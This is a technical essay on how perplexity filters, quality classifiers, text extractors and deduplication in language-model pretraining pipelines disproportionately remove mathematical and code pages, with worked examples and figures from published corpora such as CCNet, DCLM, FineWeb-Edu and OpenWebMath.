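Because the formula averages logarithms, a few very improbable tokens can raise the score of a whole document. Suppose four fifths of the tokens in an article on orbits are prose, with a perplexity of 200. The other fifth are in equations, with a perplexity of 50,000. The score for the whole article is:

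```
200^0.8 × 50,000^0.2 ≈ 603
```

The equations triple the article's perplexity, even though its prose is faultless. *Suri* (2024) describes a collection of long texts for teaching models to follow writing instructions. Its developers kept only web pages with a perplexity between 35 and 350, so they would have rejected this article. At these values, a page fails once equations make up just over a tenth of its tokens.

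Equations also produce more tokens than their length suggests. A tokenizer usually represents a common word as a single token, but it may break `\frac{4\pi^2` into many. If prose averages four characters per token and notation averages one and a half, the equations in this article make up only 9 percent of the characters but a fifth of the tokens.

### CCNet's ranking and how others use it

Most perplexity filters for web text follow *CCNet* by Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), who trained a separate 5-gram model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages to find similar web pages. The models predict each token from the previous four by counting how often short sequences occur in the training text. If a sequence is new, the model falls back on shorter ones. The method is crude, but scoring the text took only 13 percent of the pipeline's processing time.

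A 5-gram model predicts notation poorly because it uses only the previous four tokens. In `T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}`, the author chose the letters *T* and *a*, and the sentence that defines them is usually further back than that. Equations are also a small part of Wikipedia's text, so many of the sequences in a formula will be new to a model trained on it.

Wenzek and colleagues used the perplexity scores to divide the pages in each language into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail. They trained word representations on each group and tested them on analogies. The English scores were 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. This is good evidence that perplexity tracks the quality of ordinary prose, but word analogies are a poor test of the value of technical pages.

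The tail contained keyword lists, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues thought some of this text might be useful, so they didn't delete anything because of its score. Later developers turned the ranking into a filter. RedPajama, an open web corpus, includes the CCNet score with each page so that users can choose their own cutoff, as Suri did with its range of 35 to 350. A narrow range makes sense for a small collection of readable essays but would be risky for pretraining.

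CCNet can also lose technical content before it calculates any scores, when it removes duplicate paragraphs. It replaces numbers with a placeholder and strips punctuation before comparing paragraphs, so it treats "The period is 11.86 years" and "The period is 29.45 years" as duplicates.

The meaning of a perplexity score depends on the text used to train the reference model. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes a filter whose reference model was trained on text from adult websites. The filter removes documents with a perplexity below 5, because a low score means they resemble that text. It would probably keep a page of equations, which looks nothing like the text from adult websites.

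### Predictable text and leftover tags

Perplexity filters also keep some worthless pages because their text is easy to predict. If a page repeats one common sentence a hundred times, a 5-gram model gives each copy about the same low perplexity, because it predicts each word from only the previous four. A neural language model can use the earlier copies to predict the later ones, so the perplexity falls as the repetition continues. Templated pages, on which only a name or a date changes, get low perplexity for similar reasons. This is one reason some developers set a minimum perplexity as well as a maximum.

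Poor extraction can also lower a page's perplexity by leaving in HTML tags, which are highly predictable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of several sets of machine-generated web pages in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, using DistilGPT2, a small neural model. The median perplexity of each set roughly doubled once they stripped out the tags.

A cutoff is therefore tied to the extractor that produced the text. With the same doubling, a good page that scored 250 with its tags would score 500 after a cleaner extraction and fail a cutoff of 350. A team that improves its extractor without adjusting the cutoff could start losing pages it used to keep. The size of the effect on ordinary pages is unknown, and the effect may reverse with CCNet's models, because the Wikipedia text they were trained on probably contained few HTML tags.

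### How much mathematics the filters remove

No published study seems to isolate how many mathematical pages a perplexity filter removes. Nemotron-CC reports the combined losses from rules and a perplexity filter, so its results don't show how much the perplexity filter contributed.

Perplexity filters and rule-based filters need separate tests because rules alone can remove technical pages. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 real technical documents from seven open-source projects through FineWeb's pipeline, which has no perplexity filter, and only 0.3 percent survived. They attributed the losses to the Gopher rule about words without letters.

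The closest evidence on perplexity filtering comes from the scores of models trained on filtered text. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 6.3 billion tokens from Dolma that had already passed through rule-based filters. They used several methods to select half of this text and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each selection. Their perplexity filter used a small neural model, trained on a random part of the same corpus, to score the text, and removed the text with the highest and lowest perplexity. They compared this filter with random selection and with their own method, which uses only word frequencies.

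| Selection | Average of all categories | Symbolic problems | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.78 | 13.22 | – |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 15 minutes |

The perplexity filter improved the average score but cut the score on symbolic problems, such as algorithms, bracket matching and arithmetic, by 40 percent. A 137-million-parameter model showed almost the same drop, from 12.83 to 7.84, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Seo and colleagues suggest that the filter removed small but useful groups of text, such as code and mathematics.

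But they didn't count what the filter removed. Code made up 13.4 percent of the corpus, a far larger share than mathematics makes up of the web, so lost code may explain most of the drop. When the team repeated the experiment on a corpus consisting mostly of code, the perplexity filter raised the larger model's symbolic score from 9.51 to 11.21 and lowered the smaller model's only slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. A filter whose reference model was trained on code evidently does less harm to code. All the models scored close to chance on the mathematics tests in that experiment, so it can't show whether the same is true of equations.

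### Using mathematics as the reference text

The most direct fix is to train the reference model on the kind of text developers want to keep. For OpenWebMath, Paster and colleagues trained their reference model on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical papers, Stack Exchange posts, textbooks and similar sources, and removed pages with a perplexity above 15,000.

At that cutoff, the model gives a typical token a probability of only 1 in 15,000. This is very permissive, although it can't be called 43 times looser than a cutoff of 350 because scores from models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable. Even with the unfavourable numbers in the orbits example, equations would have to make up 78 percent of a page's tokens before the page failed, and a model trained on mathematics should predict equations much better than those numbers assume.

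This approach works only for pages the pipeline has already identified as mathematical, which OpenWebMath does with its MathScore classifier. It also can't make up for bad extraction. ProofPile's formulas are mostly in LaTeX, so an equation that an extractor has flattened to `T2=4π2a3GM` may still score badly.

### Setting a threshold for each source

Developers can also keep the Wikipedia models and adjust the cutoff to suit each source. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, did this for scanned documents in a mainly French and English corpus. Scanning software often misreads characters, and the resulting nonsense has a high perplexity. The team chose these maximum scores by hand:

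| Source | Maximum perplexity |
|---|---|
| American Stories (historical newspapers) | 2,310 |
| Thèses (doctoral theses) | 2,000 |
| Eurovoc (European Union documents) | 1,500 |
| HAL (research papers) | 930 |

A 5-gram model assigns high perplexity to both garbled text and equations, because both consist of unfamiliar sequences. Gouvert and colleagues set their strictest cutoff for research papers, which are more likely than newspapers to contain equations. They chose each cutoff so that few scanning errors remained in the text below it. They don't mention checking whether good papers scored above it, so a team worried about losing equations would need to read the papers above the cutoff.

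They used a single perplexity range of 10 to 1,000 for web pages in French, German, Spanish and Italian. This range is much wider than Suri's, but it does not account for Wenzek and colleagues' finding that score distributions vary by language. For scanned French books and newspapers from Gallica, a digital library, they later replaced perplexity with the scanning-quality scores supplied with the documents. Where such scores exist, they are a better choice because they measure scanning quality directly.

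Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) also used a likelihood filter to find scanning errors when building *The Common Pile v0.1*, a corpus of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Their reference model scores each word by its frequency, regardless of context. They processed each source separately and used other filters for code. Such a pipeline can apply a likelihood filter to scanned books without applying it to pages of mathematics.

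### Filtering by word frequency

Seo and colleagues' own method also ignores word order, but it measures each token's frequency as a share of the corpus it is filtering. For each passage, it computes the average logarithm of these shares and the standard deviation of the shares themselves. Ordinary prose mixes common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly steady proportions, so most passages have similar values. The filter removes the passages furthest from the median on either measure.

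This method may remove less notation because symbols such as `=` and `2` are common even when their order is unusual. Its symbolic score of 11.13 was well above the perplexity filter's 7.91 but below the 13.22 from random selection. Some of the remaining loss came from removing so much text. When the team kept about 81 percent of the corpus instead of half, the symbolic score rose to 13.04, but the overall average fell from 9.20 to 8.79.

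Filtering may still remove rare kinds of text. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1 percent of the English corpus, nearly all of it fell among the outliers. Mathematical pages are even rarer in Common Crawl, but they should be outliers less often than Chinese pages because they share most of their words with other English pages.

Seo and colleagues also inserted invented technical terms, each made of two rare tokens, into ordinary 512-token passages. With seven terms, 98 percent of the passages stayed within the middle half of the range. With nine terms, or 3.5 percent of the tokens, only 67 percent did. They consider this reassuring because a Wikipedia article's title appears only about once in a passage of that length, but it is less reassuring for pages with several unusual symbols in every paragraph.

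Adding technical text to the frequency counts reduces this risk. When Seo and colleagues calculated the frequencies from equal parts of Dolma and GitHub code, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the average from 9.20 to 9.48. The extra counting took ten minutes. The same adjustment might work for mathematics, but they tested it only with code.

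## Quality classifiers and the features they reward

Quality classifiers also compare web pages with reference material, but developers usually set them to remove far more than a perplexity filter does. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the two best-known classifiers each remove around 90 percent of the data. One comes from DCLM, a benchmark for methods of choosing training data, and the other produced FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Other teams reuse these classifiers and so select for the same features. For example, Nemotron-CC and *GneissWeb* (2025) both use the DCLM classifier.

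### The DCLM classifier

The DCLM team trained its classifier on 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). The good half has 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The rest come from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and pair each question with its most popular answer. The bad half is a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters, so it includes many good pages.

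The classifier uses fastText, which represents each word and each pair of neighbouring words as a list of numbers. It averages these lists across the document and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. This is fast enough for billions of pages. However, the average holds almost no information about word order, so the score can't depend on whether a proof is valid or an explanation makes sense. The pipeline keeps the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores.

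The choice of good examples made a large difference. The team tried several sets, trained 7-billion-parameter models on the selected text, and averaged the models' scores over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Good examples | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 |
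| No classifier | 38.3 |

The last row comes from a separate test that appears to use the same training settings. If it does, the three conventional choices performed worse than no classifier. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the winning set consists mainly of instructions and question-and-answer text, not encyclopedic prose. Many benchmark tasks are also questions, which may explain part of the set's advantage.

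### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

Penedo and colleagues based their classifier on a language model's judgments instead of a collection of good text. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turns the numbers into a score. Running the classifier on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The usual cutoff of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent, and a cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

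On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model had an F1 score of 82 percent at the cutoff of 3. This measures how well it reproduces Llama's labels, which were based on a prompt that defines education narrowly. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the prompt with only the language information added. Each page is scored on how useful it would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page earns its third point by introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth by being "perfectly suited" to teaching at those levels. An article that explains why planets move in ellipses fits this description much better than a derivation of the same result for graduate students, even if the derivation is excellent.

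The classifier also has a short input window. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) gives the embedding model's limit as 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. Unless developers split long pages into parts, the score depends only on the beginning of each page. Equations use up tokens quickly, so the window may cover only a few paragraphs of a mathematical page, and even less of the page's content if the extractor has left a menu at the top.

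### What a score means

For a classifier like DCLM's, trained to separate two sets of documents, there is an exact answer to what an ideal score would measure. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, build their analysis on it. Let p_good(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the good set, and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the general web. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the good set:

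```
score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)) = r / (1 + r)

where r = p_good(x) / p_web(x)
```

The score always rises with the ratio r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. A page can have a high ratio because pages like it are common in the good set or because they are rare on the web.

Suppose there are only three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
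|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Questions and answers | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.89 |
| Everything else | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A stricter cutoff can make the selected text less like the good set. Articles are the most common kind of page in the good set, but questions and answers score higher because the web has so few of them. Developers who keep the top 30 percent of the web get both kinds, but if they keep only the top 5 percent, they lose the articles, and 60 percent of the good set has no counterpart in the selected text.

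Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, and fastText has to estimate it from words and word pairs. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts Llama's scores rather than a ratio. An ideal version would give each page the average score that Llama gives to similar pages, regardless of how common those pages are on the web. Any bias in that score would come from Llama and its prompt.

### Drifting away from the good set

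Nait Saada and colleagues found the same drift in experiments. They trained classifiers with several different good sets, used each classifier to select text from a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the selected text. Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But with most of the good sets, stricter selection made the models better at predicting the good set only up to a point, then made them worse. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest selections produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

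To see why, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The bottom group is the part of the good set that most resembles ordinary web text, like the articles in the example above.

The team argues that losing the good-set documents that resemble the web helps, because the web contains so much noise that these documents are probably the weaker ones. In one test, the good set was the top 20 percent of the web corpus, chosen by a first classifier. A second classifier, using that 20 percent as its good examples, then picked the top 1 percent. A model trained on this filtered text reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the good set. The test mostly shows that a strict selection beats a loose one,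 and it provides little evidence about text that people have curated by hand.

### Length and format

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two sets of examples, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, has shorter documents than the web corpus, and the classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained on it gave short documents higher scores. Selecting the OpenOrca examples by length didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team also matched the web examples to the shorter lengths. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no bias toward short documents.

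DCLM's classifier may not share this preference, because it is a different type of classifier. But its examples of good text are also instructions and forum answers, so it is worth checking whether length affects its scores before running it on long manuals or proofs.

Seo and colleagues trained a fastText classifier using DCLM's recipe and read pages with the lowest and highest scores. Many pages that scored 0 were well-written and resembled news, including one that listed companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Low scores are expected for such pages because news is common on the web and rare in OpenHermes and ELI5. Many pages that scored 1 were nonsense full of symbols. Seo and colleagues suspect that symbols raise the score even when they are meaningless, because OpenHermes has much more code and mathematics than the web does.

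They don't say how common either mistake is, and they didn't test the classifier the DCLM team released. If their explanation is right, though, DCLM's classifier treats symbols in the opposite way to the Gopher rules. It would reject fewer technical pages but also accept gibberish that looks technical.

Formatting may also matter across languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, where 1 would be an identical order. Models trained on French text selected by the Nordic classifier scored 41.5, against 40.9 with the French classifier and 39.5 with no filter. The 0.6-point difference between the two classifiers is within the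 noise, because repeating the French experiments with a different random sample moved scores by 0.8.

The Nordic classifier must have relied on features that both languages share. These could be signs of real information, but Turki and colleagues acknowledge that they could also be Wikipedia's formatting or the standard layout of instruction data, which look much the same in any language. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less well with the French one, at 0.71. The team suggests that grammar close to French interfered. But this classifier also had a different set of good examples, which alone might explain the drop.

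### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style more directly. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones that NVIDIA had trained for Nemotron-CC on labels from other language models.

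| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly over the cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7 percent in the paper's abstract but 6 percent in the main text, where 7 percent is the figure for one of NVIDIA's classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. If the rewriting preserved the information, these pages had failed because of how they were written.

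The researchers sorted pages into 26 subject areas and sampled 20,000 from each. Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in every area. The original pages' scores varied widely by subject, with science among the highest. A cutoff of 3 would remove most of the text on a low-scoring subject.

Some of the increase in quality score may be deserved. A rewrite can remove leftover menus, fix bad formatting and fit more of the content into the 512-token window. Su and colleagues found that rewriting low-quality pages in Wikipedia style raised their models' average score from 52.5 to 54.0, so the rewritten text was probably better training material. The researchers who used Qwen for the rewrites don't report checking how faithfully it kept the content, and they acknowledge that the rewrites must contain some errors. Their experiment is strong evidence that presentation affects the quality score,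 but it is weaker evidence that the higher score is wrong.

A quality classifier that scores encyclopedic writing highly can reject useful pages. A knowledgeable forum post on repairing a telescope may contain the same facts as an encyclopedia article but is more likely to fall below the cutoff. Such a classifier could also give lower scores to dialects and other informal writing.

The classifier's training labels are part of the problem. Three students scored each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers chose these pages from those whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

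### How little the classifiers agree

If both classifiers measured the same quality, they should choose mostly the same pages. Su and colleagues ran them on one crawl from 2021 and counted the documents that each rated as high quality:

| Rated high by | Documents (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.15 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4.02 | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6.18 | 54.4% |

DCLM's classifier accepted only 22 percent of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had chosen. In a larger test on 13 crawls, DCLM's classifier rated 11 percent of the data as high quality, so it would have accepted roughly 11 percent of FineWeb-Edu's choices if the two classifiers' judgments were unrelated. The actual rate is about twice that but still low.

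Yet the two selections were about equally useful. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, changing only which classifier chose the web text. The FineWeb-Edu model averaged 59.0 over nine tasks and the DCLM model 58.4. Without one of those tasks, Social IQA, the DCLM model would lead by 61.5 to 60.6. Each classifier evidently rejects millions of pages that are as good for training as the ones it keeps. NVIDIA responded by combining several classifiers.

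While building Beam, Reflection compared both classifiers with judgments of quality on two sets of pages. One was a small set, picked by hand to expose particular weaknesses, that included well-written pages on taboo subjects. The other was a larger sample of ordinary web pages labeled by a language model. Reflection measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

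| Classifier | AUC, hand-picked pages | AUC, ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.648 | 0.595 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.517 | 0.664 |
| Reflection's labels, fastText | 0.746 | 0.850 |
| Reflection's own classifier | 0.913 | 0.949 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than guessing on the hand-picked pages but beat DCLM's on ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show which is better overall. The classifier in the third row uses the same fastText software as DCLM's but was trained on Reflection's labels, and its scores are much higher. The training examples evidently matter a great deal, even with such a simple classifier. Reflection's classifiers had an advantage, though, because the same language model labelled both their training data and the ordinary pages.

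Reflection acknowledges that agreement with a judge doesn't guarantee better training data either, so it trained models on English web text ranked by each classifier. A model trained with DCLM's ranking would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to match the results from Reflection's ranking on general web text.

### Why the classifiers still help

Developers still have good reason to use quality classifiers, because they improve benchmark scores. In the DCLM tests, adding the classifier raised the average score from 38.3 to 41.0. With better training settings, it rose from 39.7 to 44.1, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 25.5 to 38.3. Random guessing gives 25. In a smaller test, the classifier scored 30.2 and a perplexity filter scored 29.0. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu outperformed the other open web datasets of the time, with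 the largest gains on educational tests.

Nait Saada and colleagues attribute these gains to what the classifiers remove. Spam and broken text are common on the web and almost absent from any good set, so they get a low ratio whichever good examples the developers choose. On this account, the selected pages don't need to resemble the good set, and two classifiers can disagree about most good pages while both remove the worst ones. This explanation fits Su and colleagues' results well.

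The account also implies that high scores are less informative about quality than low ones. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted web text into bands by classifier score and trained a model on each. Models trained on average-scoring text predicted the top-scoring 5 percent better than models trained on that 5 percent did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse, and they recommend using classifiers to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

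The evidence on how strictly to filter is mixed. In DCLM, keeping 10 percent scored 41.0, compared with 39.8 for 15 percent and 38.7 for 20 percent. Turki and colleagues found the reverse with their multilingual classifier: keeping 15 percent instead of 10 raised the French score from 40.6 to 42.1. Reflection's tests suggest that the best cutoff depends on scale. It divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers, and the best number to keep grew from three in its smallest models to six in its largest. It kept nine for Beam because the full training run was much longer than any of the tests. A strict cutoff that scores best in a small experiment may therefore discard pages that a large model could use.

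Another option is to change what the classifier learns to reject. Turki and colleagues replaced the random web examples with pages that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Most of these were fluent but not very informative. This changes the denominator of the ratio, so a page gains less from merely being cleaner than the average website. Scores rose from 40.9 to 41.7 in French and from 38.6 to 38.9 in Spanish, but neither gain is larger than the 0.8-point noise in French.

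The benchmark gains are a poor guide to performance on mathematics and code. Models trained on DCLM's data did less well on both than on language tasks, which the DCLM team attributes to its focus on language understanding. Seo and colleagues also tested a fastText classifier with Wikipedia and books as its good examples. It raised their larger model's average from 5.78 to 7.09 but lowered the symbolic score from 13.22 to 11.93, a much smaller drop than their perplexity filter caused. When Nait Saada and colleagues used mathematical pages from OpenWebMath as the good examples, very strict selection lowered the score on school science, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

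Reflection trained separate quality classifiers for English prose, code and science, and used none on its mathematical pages.

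## How extraction errors and filters combine to remove whole pages

An extractor usually damages only part of a page, but most filters keep or reject the whole document, so an extraction error can cause the entire page to be removed. Suppose a reference page has a 40-word introduction above a large table. If jusText drops the table, only the introduction is left, and the Gopher rules reject the page because it has fewer than 50 words. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Arabic corpus and model, warns that this can happen to informative pages with irregular layouts.

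An extractor can also lose a whole page even before any filter runs. AlOtaibi's team ran Trafilatura on 10,000 Arabic pages and reported 3.83 million extracted words, with an average of 427 per page. That average implies only about 9,000 pages, so Trafilatura may have returned nothing for the other thousand. Resiliparse's figures cover all 10,000 pages.

However, an extractor can make a page more likely to pass the filters by removing equations, code and tables, which rules for prose tend to reject.

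### One page, two extractions

Take an invented page that derives Kepler's third law. With the equations intact, it has 300 words of prose, 40 pieces of LaTeX that contain letters, such as `\frac{4\pi^2`, and 90 bare numerals and operators, such as `=`. A filter that splits text at spaces counts all of these as words. The share of words with at least one letter is:

```
(300 + 40) / (300 + 40 + 90) = 340 / 430 = 0.79
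```

The Gopher rules require 0.80, so the page fails. It also fails C4's rule against curly brackets. Now suppose a worse extractor deletes every equation:

| | Equations kept | Equations deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 430 | 300 |
| Words with a letter | 79% | 100% |
| Gopher letter rule | Fails | Passes |
| C4 bracket rule | Fails | Passes |
| Sentences | Complete | Broken |

The damaged page enters the corpus with phrases like "the period is given by" and no formula after them. An extractor that flattens the law to `T2=4π2a3GM` would also help the page pass the filters, because they count that string as one word containing letters and it has no brackets. A team that improves its extractor but keeps its old filters can therefore lose pages that it used to keep in damaged form.

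The intact page narrowly fails the letter rule. Another 20 words of prose would bring it to exactly 0.80, but C4's rule would still exclude it because of its brackets.

Code can produce the same reversal. The programming tutorial described earlier, with 45 lines of code and five paragraphs, fails FineWeb's punctuation rule if its code is extracted intact, because only 5 of its 50 lines end in punctuation. It passes the rule if Trafilatura merges the code into five long lines, which raises the share to 5 in 10, or if jusText drops the code, which raises it to 5 in 5.

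Line endings can determine whether many pages survive filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of this output that passed the filters from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. The test used junk text, but an extractor that splits or joins lines can also change the line endings that a filter measures on a genuine page.

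Some pipelines filter smaller pieces of a page instead of rejecting the whole page. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus of text and images, applies its curly-bracket rule to each text node, a single stretch of text within the page. It also discards nodes with more than two inequality signs or with digits making up over 30 percent of the characters. The Kepler page could be kept under these rules but lose its equations, which is the same kind of damage the bad extractor causes. Where a formula is part of a sentence, the sentence would probably be removed too.

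*DeGenTWeb* reduces the effect of leftover boilerplate by deleting lines without closing punctuation before applying the Gopher rules, rather than after, so a long menu no longer counts against a good article. But this order would keep the Kepler page mainly by deleting its displayed equations before the letter rule runs.

A filter designed for mathematics can instead favour the intact version of a page. Paster and colleagues, for example, set a much lower MathScore cutoff in OpenWebMath for pages on which the extractor found LaTeX.

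### Filters that suit only one extractor

A rule may look harmless because the extractor has already removed the text it would reject. For Blu-WERP, Gowtham and colleagues found that the letter rule removed only 0.26 percent of tokens from jusText output, and the stop-word rule removed 0.05 percent. But jusText had already dropped most blocks with few stop words, including code, tables and displayed equations, so these results are poor evidence of what the same rules would remove from text extracted with Resiliparse or MinerU-HTML.

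Language filters have a similar problem. When Li and colleagues collected pages with code, they lowered the English threshold to 0.25 to allow for the code, whereas FineWeb requires 0.65. An English tutorial could fall below FineWeb's threshold if the extractor keeps a long code listing, but pass if the extractor drops it and leaves only the prose.

Quality classifiers can also depend on the extractor that produced their training examples. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained three fastText classifiers and compared them with human judgments of 50 pages of WET text and 50 pages of Trafilatura text. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that people rated three of the WET pages and 23 of the Trafilatura pages as good. They also make it possible to work out how many of those good pages each classifier accepted:

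| Good examples | Bad examples | Good WET pages accepted | Good Trafilatura pages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Deduplicated WET text | 0 of 3 | 2 of 23 |
| Wikipedia and two other Arabic collections | Raw WET text | 0 of 3 | 9 of 23 |
| Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | Raw Resiliparse text | 3 of 3 | 22 of 23 |

The first two classifiers used WET text as their bad examples, and they rejected all three good WET pages. The third accepted all three, but it also accepted 22 of the 47 bad ones. It may have learned partly to recognise Resiliparse's leftover boilerplate, which differs from the boilerplate in WET files. The sample is tiny, and the good examples changed along with the bad ones, so the experiment can't isolate the extractor's effect. The result is still a good reason to recheck a classifier after changing extractors.

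Deduplication also depends on extraction. Suppose two unrelated articles of 200 words each come from the same website, and the extractor leaves the same 1,200-word menu on both. The two pages then share about three quarters of their combined five-word runs. With FineWeb's MinHash settings, the pipeline has a 77 percent chance of treating them as duplicates and could delete one. Missing content can also make different pages look like duplicates. Two worksheets with the same instructions but different equations become exact copies if the extractor drops the equations.

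### How small differences multiply

A page has to survive every stage, so moderate differences in survival rates add up to a large one. All the rates in this example are invented:

| Stage | Mathematical pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Rule-based filters | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Quality classifier | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.021 | 0.09 |

If a crawl starts with a million pages, of which 10,000 (1 percent) are mathematical, 210 mathematical pages and 89,100 others remain after the three stages. Mathematical pages then make up about 0.24 percent of the remaining pages, less than a quarter of their original share.

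The rule-based filters reduce the share of mathematics the most. If they kept mathematical pages at the same rate as other pages, mathematics would make up 0.59 percent of the resulting data. Making the same change to extraction alone would give only 0.30 percent.

Even that small gain could disappear, because the stages affect each other. If better extraction raises the first rate from 0.70 to 0.90, but the intact equations lower the second from 0.20 to 0.15, about 200 mathematical pages survive, slightly fewer than before. Their text would be better, but a team that looked only at the page count would miss the improvement.

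The invented 0.20 for the rule-based filters is not extreme, because Reflection found that the Gopher rules would keep only 12 to 20 percent of the tokens in its curated technical data. That range is a share of tokens, not pages, and comparable figures for the other two stages don't seem to exist.

Measured rates can be multiplied only if each one covers the pages that reached that stage. Rates from separate tests of each filter can give the wrong answer, because filters often reject the same pages. In the Blu-WERP paper, for example, Gowtham and colleagues list the share of tokens that each of 24 filter settings removed from jusText output, and the shares add up to about 109 percent. They probably tested each filter on text that others would also have removed. If the filters acted independently, 31 percent of the tokens would survive all of them, but the paper reports that 50 percent did.

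### Three extractors, one pipeline

The best evidence that extraction affects which pages survive comes from Li and colleagues, who compared three extractors. They ran DCLM's filters and deduplication separately on each extractor's text and, in the last step, kept the top-scoring 11 percent.

Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61 percent passed with only one. This suggests that the extractors differed in more than small details of the text, since otherwise most pages should have had the same result with every extractor.

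Some of the mismatch comes from deduplication rather than damaged text. If pages A and B are near copies, the deduplication run for Resiliparse may keep A while the run for Trafilatura keeps B. Each page then seems to have survived with only one extractor, although both runs kept nearly the same content.

Li and colleagues checked for this by combining the three sets and deduplicating again. They report that this removed 7 to 8 percent of the tokens, although the published totals give 6 to 7 percent. We can roughly estimate how much of the mismatch such copies could explain. The estimate starts with 100 surviving pages, 61 of which survive under only one extractor, and assumes that the second deduplication removes 8. Duplicates would explain the most if those 8 pages and their 8 copies were all among the 61. If the separate runs had kept the same copies, there would then be 92 pages, 45 of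 them (49 percent) from only one extractor. This treats the share of tokens removed as a share of pages, and the second run may have missed copies that the extractors had formatted differently. Even so, duplicates probably explain only a minority of the mismatch.

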